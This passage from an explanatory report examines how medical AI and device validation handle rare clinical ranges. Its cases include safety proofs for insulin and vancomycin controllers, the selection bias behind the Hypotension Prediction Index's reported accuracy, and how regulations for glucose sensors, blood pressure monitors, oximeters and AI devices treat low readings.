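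Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues also ran the twin-network search on the population model to check that each part moves in the right direction. Two of the ten networks passed completely, and the others had only tiny violations, at most 0.02 mg/dL for blood glucose. The researchers did not run this check on the personal networks, which receive the insulin effects as inputs and add their own change to glucose at each step. The personal networks could therefore reverse a response verified in the population model.

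### A proof for an insulin controller

Proving that a whole treatment loop is safe requires a model of the patient as well as the controller. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove that their insulin controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL indefinitely. The controller is a fixed formula, not a neural network. The proof is about the Bergman minimal model, which describes the patient with three quantities: glucose, the insulin in the blood and the delayed effect of that insulin. The equation for glucose is

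dG/dt = −S_G × G − X × (G + G_b) + D

where G is the difference from the person's usual glucose G_b, X is the delayed insulin effect and D is glucose from food. The proof covers every patient whose parameters lie within stated ranges and every meal below a stated size, as long as six conditions on the controller's settings hold.

The lower limit depends on what happens after the controller stops the pump. As *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which describes a safety backup for learned controllers, points out, a controller has no stronger action against an excessive dose. In Singh and colleagues' example, the usual glucose is 80 mg/dL, so G is −10 at the lower limit of 70. With the average value of S_G, 0.028 per minute, the body raises glucose by 0.28 mg/dL per minute on its own. The proof therefore requires

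0.28 > remaining insulin effect × 70

which means that the remaining effect must be below 0.004 per minute. At 70 mg/dL, any influence missing from the model that lowers glucose by more than 0.28 mg/dL per minute can break the guarantee. Exercise could do this, since glucose can fall by 2 mg/dL per minute or more. But the model has no exercise, and D can only raise glucose.

The model also delivers insulin directly into the blood, so it leaves out the slow absorption from under the skin. Singh and colleagues leave this delay and the sensor's delay to future work. They also treat three standard deviations as a hard limit on the error in the controller's estimates. If the errors were normally distributed, about 0.27% of them would exceed this limit. With a reading every five minutes, that is nearly one a day for each estimated quantity.

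### Statistical checks on simulated patients

When a proof is impossible, researchers can run the loop on many randomly chosen virtual patients and estimate how often it fails. Singh and colleagues ran 300 three-day simulations of the Bergman model in three groups of 100, varying the patients' main parameters by up to 30%, the meals, or both. Glucose stayed in the target range throughout. By the rule of three, 100 successes put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3% for each group. Thousands more simulations would take little computation and would lower the bound, but it would still apply only to patients and meals drawn in the same way from the same model.

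Singh and colleagues then tested the controller on six virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source simulator based on UVA/Padova whose model has 13 quantities instead of three. With three meals, glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 6.6% of the time, so the upper limit did not carry over to the more detailed model. None of the six had low glucose, but even if they were a random sample of virtual patients, the upper bound on the share who would have it is 39%. Singh and colleagues describe extending the proof to this larger model as an open problem.

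Simulation is more convincing when it reveals a failure. One controller in the comparison kept glucose above 70 mg/dL for a virtual patient with average parameters. When Singh and colleagues tripled the patient's response to insulin, glucose was below that level 34.6% of the time. A developer could reject or redesign that controller before anyone used it.

### A proof for vancomycin doses

*Vancomycert* applies a similar approach to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. A neural network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The researchers trained it on synthetic data that imitate clinicians' dosing decisions. The proof applies to a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single volume that absorbs and eliminates the drug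 at fixed rates.

The safety argument has three steps:

1. Calculate p, the largest rise in concentration that one unit of the drug causes.
2. Check that the network's dose always satisfies c + p × dose ≤ the toxic limit, for every current concentration c up to that limit.
3. Give the next dose only after the previous one has peaked. The old drug is then declining, so c + p × dose is at least as high as any concentration before the next dose. The same reasoning applies to every later dose.

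An automated solver checks the network, and a proof assistant, which verifies each step of a mathematical argument, extends the result to unlimited time. The check covers every concentration up to the limit, so its reliability doesn't depend on how often each concentration appears in the synthetic data. But it tests only for overdosing, so a network that never gave any antibiotic would pass.

The value of p depends on the patient's absorption, elimination and body volume. If the patient's kidneys fail, elimination slows and each dose raises the concentration more than the model predicts. The network receives the new concentration before each dose, which limits the error but does not remove it. This gap is serious because vancomycin itself can damage the kidneys, and the paper cites a rate of 31.7% for such damage in clinical practice.

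### From a safe simulation to a safe patient

For an insulin controller, the argument that a patient will be safe because the simulated loop is safe has five premises:

1. In the patient model, the controller keeps glucose in range for every patient and meal in the stated sets.
2. The model's equations match the patient's response to insulin and food wherever glucose may go.
3. The patient's parameters are within the stated ranges and stay there.
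4. Nothing outside the model has a large effect on the patient's glucose.
5. The sensor, the controller's estimates and the pump are as accurate as the model requires.

A proof establishes only premise 1, and random simulation supports a weaker version of it. The other premises need evidence from patients.

A shortage of low readings most directly weakens premise 2. The eight-equation simulator had been validated on clinical data, yet its simulated patients spent twice as long below 70 mg/dL as real people did. Premise 3 is also hard to check, because ranges based on study participants may exclude people unusually prone to lows, and exercise can temporarily make anyone more sensitive to insulin. Premise 4 is least secure in the situations that cause many lows, such as exercise or a skipped meal after a dose. As for premise 5, a sensor that lags reads too high while glucose is falling, which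 is when the controller should stop insulin.

The model's accuracy at deeper lows matters because the theorem guarantees that glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL only if all five premises hold and the patient starts within the range. If one premise fails and glucose drops to 65, the proof no longer limits how far it will fall or how long the low will last. The patient's safety then depends on physiology that the three-quantity model was not designed to represent.

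Developers could test premise 2 directly by comparing the model's predictions with real lows not used to fit it. To be 95% confident that the error stays within a chosen limit in at least 95% of lows, they would need at least 59 independent lows, all with errors within that limit. The lows would also have to occur under different treatments, including some in which insulin delivery continued.

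## A hypotension alarm trained without the borderline range

Low glucose readings are scarce in patient data mainly because treatment prevents them. The Hypotension Prediction Index has a different problem, because its developers left out of the training data a range of blood pressures that is common during surgery. The index is a commercial alarm from Edwards Lifesciences that warns anesthesiologists of hypotension, or low blood pressure. Hypotension here means a mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

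A monitor records the pressure wave of each heartbeat through a catheter in an artery or a cuff on a finger. A logistic regression model converts 23 features of the wave into a number from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning a higher risk of hypotension. The usual alarm threshold is 85. According to Edwards Lifesciences' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, the number updates every 20 seconds, and a pop-up warning appears if it stays high for two updates in a row or reaches 100.

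Hatib and colleagues introduced the index in 2018. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, their index predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with 92% sensitivity, 92% specificity, and an ROC-AUC of 0.97. Fifteen minutes ahead, the ROC-AUC was still 0.95.

### How the developers selected their data

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, quote the rule that Hatib and colleagues used to select readings for training and testing:

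- For an event, they found a period of hypotension and took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before it. The pressure in that earlier reading could have any value.
- For a non-event, they found 30 minutes in which every pressure was above 75 mmHg, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension. They took the reading in the middle.

The data could therefore include a reading below 75 only as an event. If a patient's pressure was 70 and then recovered to 80 without any hypotension, the 70 reading was in neither group.

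A hypothetical example shows the effect on accuracy. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 readings from surgery, and hypotension follows 100 of them.

| Current MAP (mmHg) | Hypotension follows | No hypotension follows | Risk in all data | Risk in selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to under 70 | 40 | 90 | 31% | 100% |
| 70 to under 75 | 30 | 180 | 14% | 100% |
| 75 to 85 | 20 | 270 | 7% | 7% |
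| Above 85 | 10 | 360 | 3% | 3% |

An alarm that sounds whenever the current pressure is below 75 catches 70 of the 100 events and goes off falsely for 270 of the 900 non-events. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, and its positive predictive value is 21%. The selection rule deletes those 270 non-events. Sensitivity stays at 70%, but specificity and positive predictive value both rise to 100%. If readings in the same row count as ties, the ROC-AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.89, although the alarm is the same and the patients are no easier to predict.

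The rule also affects what a model learns. Suppose pressure is falling in 60 of the 210 readings between 70 and 75, and hypotension follows 25 of these 60 but only 5 of the other 150. In the full data, the risk is 42% when pressure is falling and 3% when it isn't. In the selected data, only the 30 events remain in this range, so the risk is 100% in both cases. The best prediction for any reading below 75 is then "hypotension", and other features of the wave can't improve on it. Logistic regression gives each feature the same weight at every pressure, so a model could still learn something about falling pressure from readings above 75, but the selection would push it toward relying on the current pressure.

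### The 2022 critique

Enevoldsen and Vistisen became suspicious because of the shape of the original ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against specificity for every alarm threshold. Five minutes before hypotension, one threshold had a specificity of about 100% and a sensitivity above 60%, so the index would have caught most events with almost no false alarms. They considered this highly improbable. They then simulated pressures before events and non-events, deleted the non-events below 75, and got a curve with the same unusual shape.

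Their simulation used invented data, and the formula for the index is secret, so they could show that the selection rule produces such a curve, but not how much of the index's accuracy came from the rule. Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues provide some evidence from real patients. They predicted hypotension by extending a straight line through two recent pressures, and the ROC-AUC of this method rose from 0.69 to 0.88 when they restricted the non-events in a similar way.

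Most later tests of the index did not resolve the question. Enevoldsen and Vistisen found eight. Three used the original selection rule, including *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive arterial pressure waveforms*, which took non-events only from periods above 75. Three others had similarly shaped curves but did not explain how they chose non-events. Ranucci and colleagues avoided the bias by taking readings from before both events and non-events. Their ROC-AUC was only 0.768, but they had just 77 events.

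Only one of the eight studies compared the index with current pressure. The index did much better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.926 against 0.807, but only its curve had the suspicious shape. Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not explain this from the published methods. Hatib and colleagues had compared the index with the recent change in pressure, which is a weak predictor because a fall from 100 to 90 is much less worrying than a fall from 80 to 70.

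The two critics, Vistisen and Enevoldsen, returned to the subject in a 2024 position paper, *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*. They discuss a correction that retracted the main conclusion of one published validation study. They argue that the index needs new validation or complete redevelopment, and that it should have to outperform a free alarm set at a MAP between 70 and 75.

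### A reanalysis of nine studies

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) responded in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* by reanalyzing data from nine earlier studies with 2,022 patients and 24,654 hypotensive events. Five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards Lifesciences by publication, and most of the others had received fees or research funding from the company.

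They first repeated the original selection. They then used every reading except those that were unreliable, were taken during hypotension or seemed to follow treatment, and checked whether hypotension occurred in the next 5, 10 or 15 minutes. The table shows the ROC-AUC for each method.

| Minutes ahead | Index, original selection | Index, all usable readings | Current MAP, all usable readings |
|---|---|---|---|
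| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the index is accurate with either method, and its ROC-AUC did fall only slightly. But the two methods also differ in timing. The original selection uses readings exactly five minutes before hypotension, while the new analysis includes readings only two or three minutes before it, when prediction is easier. This difference may have hidden part of the loss from restoring the borderline readings. A more serious problem for the index is that the pressure already shown on the monitor predicted hypotension at least as well as the index did (last column).

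Davies and colleagues argue that the index and MAP should not be treated as interchangeable. None of the index's 23 features is the mean, systolic or diastolic pressure, and at a MAP of 75 the index can be anywhere from 7 to 98. They take this range as proof that the index did not learn to expect hypotension at every pressure below 75. However, 75 is at the edge of the excluded range, so the index values at 70 would be a better test. Combinations of other features can also track pressure closely, and in these data current MAP explained 77% of the variation in the index.

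They also point out that the current value of any slowly changing measurement predicts its later values. For example, the current heart rate predicted a heart rate below 60 ten minutes later with a ROC-AUC of 0.973. A ROC-AUC of 0.93 for current pressure is therefore unimpressive, but the same reasoning applies to the index. A new alarm is useful to the extent that it predicts hypotension better than current pressure does.

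Their most practical objection is that an alarm based on pressure would lead to too much treatment. Only 18% of readings at a MAP of 72 were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so treating at that level would be unnecessary 82% of the time. This figure leaves out readings below 72, which would also set off the alarm and carry a higher risk. It should also be compared with the share of the index's alarms that are false.

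### The index against a plain pressure alarm

In *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues compared the index with current mean arterial pressure (MAP) in 100 patients. An alarm at a MAP of 73 mmHg matched the index's default alarm 97% of the time. For hypotension within five minutes, the ROC-AUC was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for current MAP. The positive predictive value was 31.9% for the index and 32.9% for a MAP threshold of 72 mmHg, so about two in three alarms were false with either method. Hatib and colleagues had reported a positive predictive value of 93.2% at a lower alarm threshold, but that figure depended on the mix of cases they had selected.

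*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) covers 91 patients with 448 hypotensive events. The doctors could not see the index during these operations, so they could not have made a correct alarm look false by responding to it and preventing the hypotension. An alarm counted as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

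| Alarm | Average warning | Missed events | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above | 2.4 minutes | 1.1% | 31% |
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds (pop-up) | 2.6 minutes | 1.1% | 56% |
| MAP below 70 | 1.8 minutes | 1.4% | 32% |
| MAP below 72 | 2.2 minutes | 0.8% | 27% |
| MAP below 75 | 3.5 minutes | 3.0% | 20% |

The pop-up gives far fewer false alarms than any of the pressure alarms, mostly because of its 40-second delay. When Rellum and colleagues applied the same delay to a MAP alarm at 72, its positive predictive value rose to 50%. The delayed alarm missed 0.5% of events and gave the same warning time as the pop-up.

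The remaining difference between 56% and 50% could be partly due to chance. An alarm that catches nearly all of 448 events with a positive predictive value of 56% must go off about 800 times, which gives a margin of error of at least 3 percentage points. The paper's margins of about 0.2 points are too narrow for that number of alarms.

The warnings were also short. Hatib and colleagues reported accuracy 5 to 15 minutes before hypotension, but in this study the pop-up was typically on for less than three minutes before hypotension began. That may be enough time to give a fast-acting drug but not to find and treat the cause. Monitors don't yet have a pressure alarm with a 40-second delay, and Rellum and colleagues note that such an alarm would need its own clinical trials.

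### Borderline pressures in Sweden and Korea

Chaari, Winski and colleagues (2025), in *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, studied how the share of borderline pressures affects accuracy. Rather than test the index, they trained a neural network on 20-second pressure recordings to predict whether hypotension would begin in the next five minutes, and kept non-events with pressures between 65 and 75.

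The data came from three groups of patients: 419 who had open abdominal surgery at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, 438 who had similar operations at Seoul National University Hospital in Korea, and 1,526 who had other operations at the Seoul hospital. In the Swedish group, 49% of non-events were in the borderline range, compared with 18–20% in the two Korean groups. Chaari and colleagues suggest that the Swedish doctors may have aimed to keep MAP near 75 mmHg instead of well above it.

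The table shows the ROC-AUC for the network and for a simple threshold on current pressure.

| Method | Tested on Swedish patients | Tested on similar Korean patients | Tested on other Korean patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Swedish patients | 0.644 | 0.683 | 0.706 |
| Network trained on similar Korean patients | 0.633 | 0.803 | 0.806 |
| Network trained on other Korean patients | 0.638 | 0.792 | 0.806 |
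| Current MAP | 0.619 | 0.785 | 0.798 |

Prediction was much harder in Sweden. The average pressure before hypotension was about 74 mmHg in all three groups, but before non-events it was 76 in Sweden and 86 to 88 in Korea. Another table in the paper gives larger gaps, but the Swedish gap is still by far the smallest. When the researchers selected readings to make the gap about 5 mmHg in every group, the ROC-AUC was between 0.72 and 0.73 in all three. Most of the difference in ROC-AUC between the hospitals therefore came from the mix of pressures in the data, even though nobody had removed the borderline range.

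The network performed little better than a threshold on current blood pressure. Its advantage in ROC-AUC was largest in the Swedish data, which Chaari and colleagues see as a sign that it helps in ambiguous cases. But when they set both methods to a specificity of 80%, the network caught 39% of the Swedish events and the pressure threshold caught 40%.

The Swedish network scored higher in Korea than in Sweden, probably because the Korean cases were easier. Chaari and colleagues conclude from the higher score that training on many borderline cases helped the network transfer to other hospitals, but the table doesn't support this. On Korean patients, the Swedish network did much worse than the networks trained in Korea, and worse than using current pressure alone. The Korean networks did almost as well on Swedish patients as the Swedish network did.

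### Why an excluded range is harder to notice than a rare one

Borderline pressures are common, making up nearly half of the Swedish non-events. They were left out of the index's training data by choice, so the warning signs and the remedy differ from those for a range where data are scarce.

When a range is rare, a wide confidence interval shows the uncertainty, but excluding a range can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. In the hypothetical hospital, the alarm at 75 raises no false alarms in the 630 selected non-events. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its false alarm rate is 3/630, or about 0.5%, but its true rate is 30%. With ten times as many patients selected in the same way, the bound would fall to 0.05% and the true rate would still be 30%.

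Rebalancing can't fill an excluded range, but data for that range can be much easier to obtain than data for a rare one. The missing readings are in the same recordings, so developers only need to change the selection rule and don't have to wait for more patients.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest choosing non-events by what happened later, then taking the reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was then. They would allow an additional analysis that leaves out borderline outcomes, as long as the earlier readings are unrestricted. Davies and colleagues defend leaving out pressures between 65 and 75 because experts disagree about whether they harm patients. That disagreement could justify leaving out patients whose later pressure is borderline, but not those whose current pressure is borderline and later recovers, because an alarm has to distinguish them from patients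 who go on to have hypotension.

### What the trials show

By 2022, three of the four randomized trials of the index had found that it reduced hypotension during surgery. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, doctors treated half of 99 patients with fluids or drugs when the index reached 85. The main measure was how far MAP fell below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole monitoring time. The median was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg with usual care. Patients in the index group also had more high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

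The largest of the four trials, with 214 patients, found no reduction in hypotension. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the trial's researchers thought anesthesiologists may have ignored the alarms, or not followed them because the warning time was short or the treatment instructions were complex.

Reducing hypotension helps patients only if it prevents harm. *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients* reports on 697 patients, 62 of whom developed kidney injury within three days. Each additional 10 mmHg-minutes below a MAP of 65 was associated with 3% higher odds of kidney injury. At that rate, ten minutes at a MAP of 55 (100 mmHg-minutes) would mean about 34% higher odds. The researchers adjusted for other known risks, but heavy bleeding or poor health could still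 have caused both the hypotension and the kidney injury.

Trials have not shown that preventing hypotension with the index protects the kidneys. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues of 150 patients who had lung surgery. The group treated according to the index had fewer and shorter periods of hypotension, but 5 of its 75 patients had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the control group (p = 0.72). With so few cases, the trial could have missed a real benefit or harm. If 9% of patients normally have kidney injury, a trial would need about 1,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 6%.

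Mukkamala, Schnetz and Khanna (2025) review the field in *Intraoperative hypotension prediction* and conclude that prediction methods can shorten hypotension but have not been convincingly shown to improve clinical outcomes. The meta-analysis *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* collected the published ROC-AUC from each study of the index, but averaging these figures would not remove the bias from studies that excluded borderline pressures.

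### Why a successful trial does not validate the prediction

The trials test whether the alarm reduces hypotension, while the accuracy studies test how well it predicts hypotension. An alarm can reduce hypotension without predicting it better than the current pressure does, because it can make doctors pay more attention to blood pressure or prompt them to start treatment at a MAP of 73 instead of waiting until it falls below 65.

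An alarm that goes off once in every operation cannot tell patients apart, but it could still reduce hypotension in a trial. If 20 of 100 patients would have hypotension without treatment, and doctors respond to every alarm with a treatment that prevents three-quarters of cases, only 5 patients would have hypotension. This is a 75% reduction, but 80 patients would receive treatment they did not need. The extra phenylephrine and high blood pressure in the 99-patient trial suggest that some unnecessary treatment also occurred there.

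Conversely, a very accurate alarm would have no effect in a trial if doctors ignored it. Successful treatment also makes accuracy harder to measure during a trial, because a correct alarm looks false when the doctor prevents the hypotension.

A trial can isolate the contribution of the prediction only if the comparison group gets the same treatment instructions. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* partly follows this design. It compared three groups of patients having major surgery on the face and jaw, who received usual care, treatment under a fixed protocol, or protocol-based treatment guided by the index. Combining the index with the protocol reportedly reduced hypotension, but the trial was a small pilot study and had no group with a plain pressure alarm. To find out what the index adds, a trial would have to compare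 it with an alarm at a MAP of 72 or 73, using the same 40-second delay and the same treatment protocol in both groups.

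## What regulators and standards ask for in each range

Regulators can set separate accuracy limits for each clinical range or ask developers for data that represent the intended patients. Some rules for measuring devices set separate limits, and others require tests to include enough rare readings. The main rules for software that learns from data are more general and set no numerical limit for any clinical range.

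### Glucose sensors

The most detailed limits are in 21 CFR 862.1355, a US regulation for integrated continuous glucose monitors, which can send readings to other devices such as automated insulin pumps. The FDA set the limits in 2018 when it authorized the Dexcom G6, and published them in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). The FDA's device database still listed these monitors under the same regulation in April 2026.

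Manufacturers must compare sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The table shows the limits for adults.

| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Narrow tolerance | Share required | Wide tolerance | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | Over 85% | 40 mg/dL | Over 98% |
| 70–180 | 15% | Over 70% | 40% | Over 99% |
| Above 180 | 15% | Over 80% | 40% | Over 99% |

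The sensor must never read below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180 mg/dL, or above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. At most 1% of readings may show a clear rise while blood glucose is falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute. Across the whole scale, more than 87% of readings must be within 20% of blood glucose. This last limit would give little protection by itself, because if lows were rare in the test, a sensor could meet it even with every low reading wrong.

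The required shares apply to the lower 95% confidence bound, so a manufacturer with few low readings can't pass even with perfect results. Meeting the 98% requirement takes at least 149 independent low readings, all within 40 mg/dL. The regulation doesn't specify a minimum number of participants or how to account for repeated readings from one person. It requires a study that covers the sensor's whole measuring range. Manufacturers usually obtain the low readings by lowering volunteers' glucose under medical supervision.

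The limits group readings by the value the sensor shows, so a low that the sensor misses can count as a middle-range reading. Suppose a sensor shows 75 on half of the occasions when blood glucose is 55, and is otherwise accurate. Each of these errors is 36% of the true value, which is outside the narrow tolerance but inside the wide one. Because nearly 30% of middle-range readings may fall outside the narrow tolerance, the sensor could meet every limit in the table while missing half of the lows at 55.

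The labeling rules partly make up for this by requiring manufacturers to describe accuracy in five ranges of blood glucose, including below 54 mg/dL and from 54 to 70 mg/dL, and to report how many alerts were missed or false. A doctor could find the missed lows on the label, but the regulation sets no minimum for these figures. It also covers only current readings, so a network that uses them to forecast glucose an hour ahead does not have to meet the regulation's accuracy limits.

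### Blood pressure monitors

The international standard ISO 81060-2 requires researchers to recruit people with unusual blood pressures. *Recommendations and Practical Guidance for Performing and Reporting Validation Studies* (Stergiou, Palatini and colleagues) explains how to apply the standard's 2018 edition to automatic cuff monitors. A general-population study needs at least 85 people. Two trained observers with stethoscopes measure each person's pressure four times, alternating with three readings from the monitor, which gives 255 comparisons.

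The observers' readings must include these minimum shares:

| | Low | Raised | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 5% at or below 100 mmHg | 20% at or above 140 | 5% at or above 160 |
| Diastolic pressure | 5% at or below 60 mmHg | 20% at or above 85 | 5% at or above 100 |

Researchers can fill these quotas without changing a volunteer's blood pressure. In the sample report from Stergiou and colleagues, the participants came from a hypertension clinic and the hospital's staff. But the quotas are small. A study of 85 people has 340 observer readings, so 5% is 17 readings, which five people could supply.

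The standard applies the AAMI limits described earlier (5 mmHg for the average error and 8 mmHg for the SD) to all 255 comparisons together, not to each pressure range separately. A second limit applies to the SD of people's average errors. Suppose a monitor reads 20 mmHg too high for the five people with low systolic pressure, and its errors for the other 80 people average zero and vary as much as in the sample report. The overall average error would be 1.2 mmHg and the SD 7.8 mmHg. The monitor would pass both limits, although it would show a pressure of 90 as 110. Researchers must also plot every error against pressure, so a careful reader could spot the problem.

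The standard excludes people with an irregular heartbeat and most of those whose systolic pressure varies by more than 12 mmHg between the observers' readings. A passing result is therefore weak evidence of accuracy while pressure is changing quickly, as it often does during surgery. Stergiou and colleagues also warn that the standard is unsuitable for continuous cuffless monitors, the kind of device in which many networks trained on PulseDB would be used.

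### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen, usually by shining light through a finger. Healthy people rarely have low saturation, so researchers lower it in a laboratory and compare the oximeter's readings with the saturation measured in arterial blood samples. According to Medical Brief, the FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing at saturations of 70–100% in at least 10 healthy adults. It also recommended that at least two of them, or 15% of the group if that was more, have dark skin, because oximeters can miss low oxygen in people with darker skin.

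This design can produce many low readings from each volunteer, but the accuracy limit applies to a single RMSE calculated over the whole range from 70% to 100%. The FDA's 2013 guidance allows 3 percentage points, and a 2017 ISO standard allows 4. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* reports tests of 34 oximeters against these limits and against stricter criteria that the researchers expected to be introduced later. In groups of 24 people, 28 oximeters met the ISO limit and 22 met the FDA limit. Only one met the stricter criteria expected from the FDA.

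For 18 of the 34 oximeters, the result could change from pass to fail depending on which participants the researchers included. Inducing low oxygen levels produces enough readings in the rare range but does not make up for having few participants.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed new recommendations in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which was still a draft in April 2026. MedTech Dive reports that the draft raises the recommended number of participants to 150 or more. While preparing the update, the FDA also proposed that the average error should differ between skin tones by less than 1.5 percentage points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%.

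Even a larger study of this kind excludes saturations below 70%, because lowering volunteers' oxygen that far would be dangerous. Healthy volunteers also differ from the patients whose oxygen is most likely to fall, who may have poor circulation or severe lung disease.

### Rules for learned software

The main US document is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which Morrison Foerster (2025) summarize. It recommends what developers should submit and how they should design and maintain their software. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the guidance encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor the device after release. The FDA's guidance agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of documents to publish if resources allow.

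The guidance covers everything from image analysis to insulin dosing, so it could hardly set a limit for each clinical range. The FDA can still set such limits for one type of device, as it did for glucose sensors. The agency is also developing other AI policies, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that it was still planning its approach to generative AI.

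Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also assess whether they have enough suitable data and identify gaps. Article 10 sets no minimum number of readings and no accuracy limit for each range, though a careful developer could take its requirements as a reason to count low readings.

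These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a July 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the new date without meeting them, unless its design changes materially. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also allows the European Commission to limit AI Act duties where product law gives equal protection.

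The duties may change again before they take effect. In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the EU's medical device laws. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the proposal would exempt AI medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific rules later. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026.

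Campaigners and industry disagree about the effect. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* replies that the change would not reduce oversight, and that the risk from an AI-enabled glucose monitor is inseparable from the device. For rare ranges, the outcome may matter less than either side suggests, because neither the AI Act nor the general device law sets accuracy limits by range. Technical standards could add them, but Cooley notes that many of the AI Act's duties were postponed mainly because its standards were delayed.

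Assurance guidance addresses imbalance more directly. AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, lists balance as a data requirement alongside relevance, completeness and accuracy. The developer decides what balance means for the system and has to justify the choice. In the insulin pump assurance case described earlier, only about 250 simulated readings were low. Under AMLAS, a developer could still use that data but would have to explain why 250 low readings were enough.

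The table compares these documents.

| Document | Approach to rare readings | Accuracy limits by range |
|---|---|---|
| US glucose monitor regulation | Study must cover the whole measuring range | Yes |
| ISO 81060-2 | Minimum shares of low and high pressures | No |
| FDA oximeter guidance, 2013 | Researchers induce low oxygen | No |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Representative data | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Representative data, with gaps identified | No |
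| AMLAS | Developer defines and justifies balance | No |

### Representative data and sufficient data

Even a perfectly representative sample of patients can include too few rare cases. A sample with the same proportions as DiaData would need about 3,700 independent readings to include the 149 low readings that the US sensor limits require.

Rules on representative data also tend to focus on groups of people, such as those defined by age, sex or skin tone, whereas low glucose is a temporary state. A dataset could have the right mix of people and still contain almost no low readings if everyone's glucose was well controlled during the study.

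Developers can solve the shortage by collecting extra rare cases, but the data then no longer have the same proportions as the population. In testing, they can correct for this by weighting the result for each range by its share of the population. Suppose that a test set has equal numbers of low, in-range and high readings, and that a sensor is accurate for 88%, 75% and 85% of them, respectively. The overall figure is 83%. Weighting the three results by DiaData's proportions gives 79%, which is the better estimate for ordinary use. Weighting cannot make an estimate based on a handful of severe lows precise, so collecting too many rare cases is safer than collecting too few.

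This correction works only if the extra cases are typical of their range. A low that researchers induce in a resting volunteer differs from one that follows exercise or a skipped meal. A test can therefore contain enough low readings without representing the lows that patients have. The difference could be large for a forecasting model, because the model predicts a low from the events that precede it.

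### An audit of 1,357 AI devices

Lunde (2026) looked for trials and publications on all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three (0.2%) had studies of patient-centered outcomes, such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Most of the studies (62%) were observational, with small, homogeneous patient groups, and the studies often excluded vulnerable people and reported few results for subgroups.

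These figures show that doctors have little public trial evidence that AI devices help patients. The audit did not count rare cases or compare errors by range, so the figures don't measure how the devices perform in rare ranges. A manufacturer may have tested a device on many low readings and given the results only to the FDA. Many of the devices analyze medical images, so they do not predict a quantity with clinical ranges.

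More trials would not necessarily fill this gap either, because a trial can show that an alarm helps patients overall but include too few severe events to measure its accuracy on them. The audit's findings on small groups and excluded patients are more relevant to rare ranges, since small groups and exclusions both make a study less likely to include enough dangerous readings.

### Arguments for and against limits by range

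One argument for separate limits is that a monitor can pass the blood pressure standard despite large errors in everyone with low pressure. Supporters can also argue that requirements work better than recommendations. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of oximeter clearance summaries since 2013 mention testing on diverse skin tones, although the FDA had recommended such testing. Some manufacturers may have done the tests without mentioning them, but patients and doctors can't tell whether they did.

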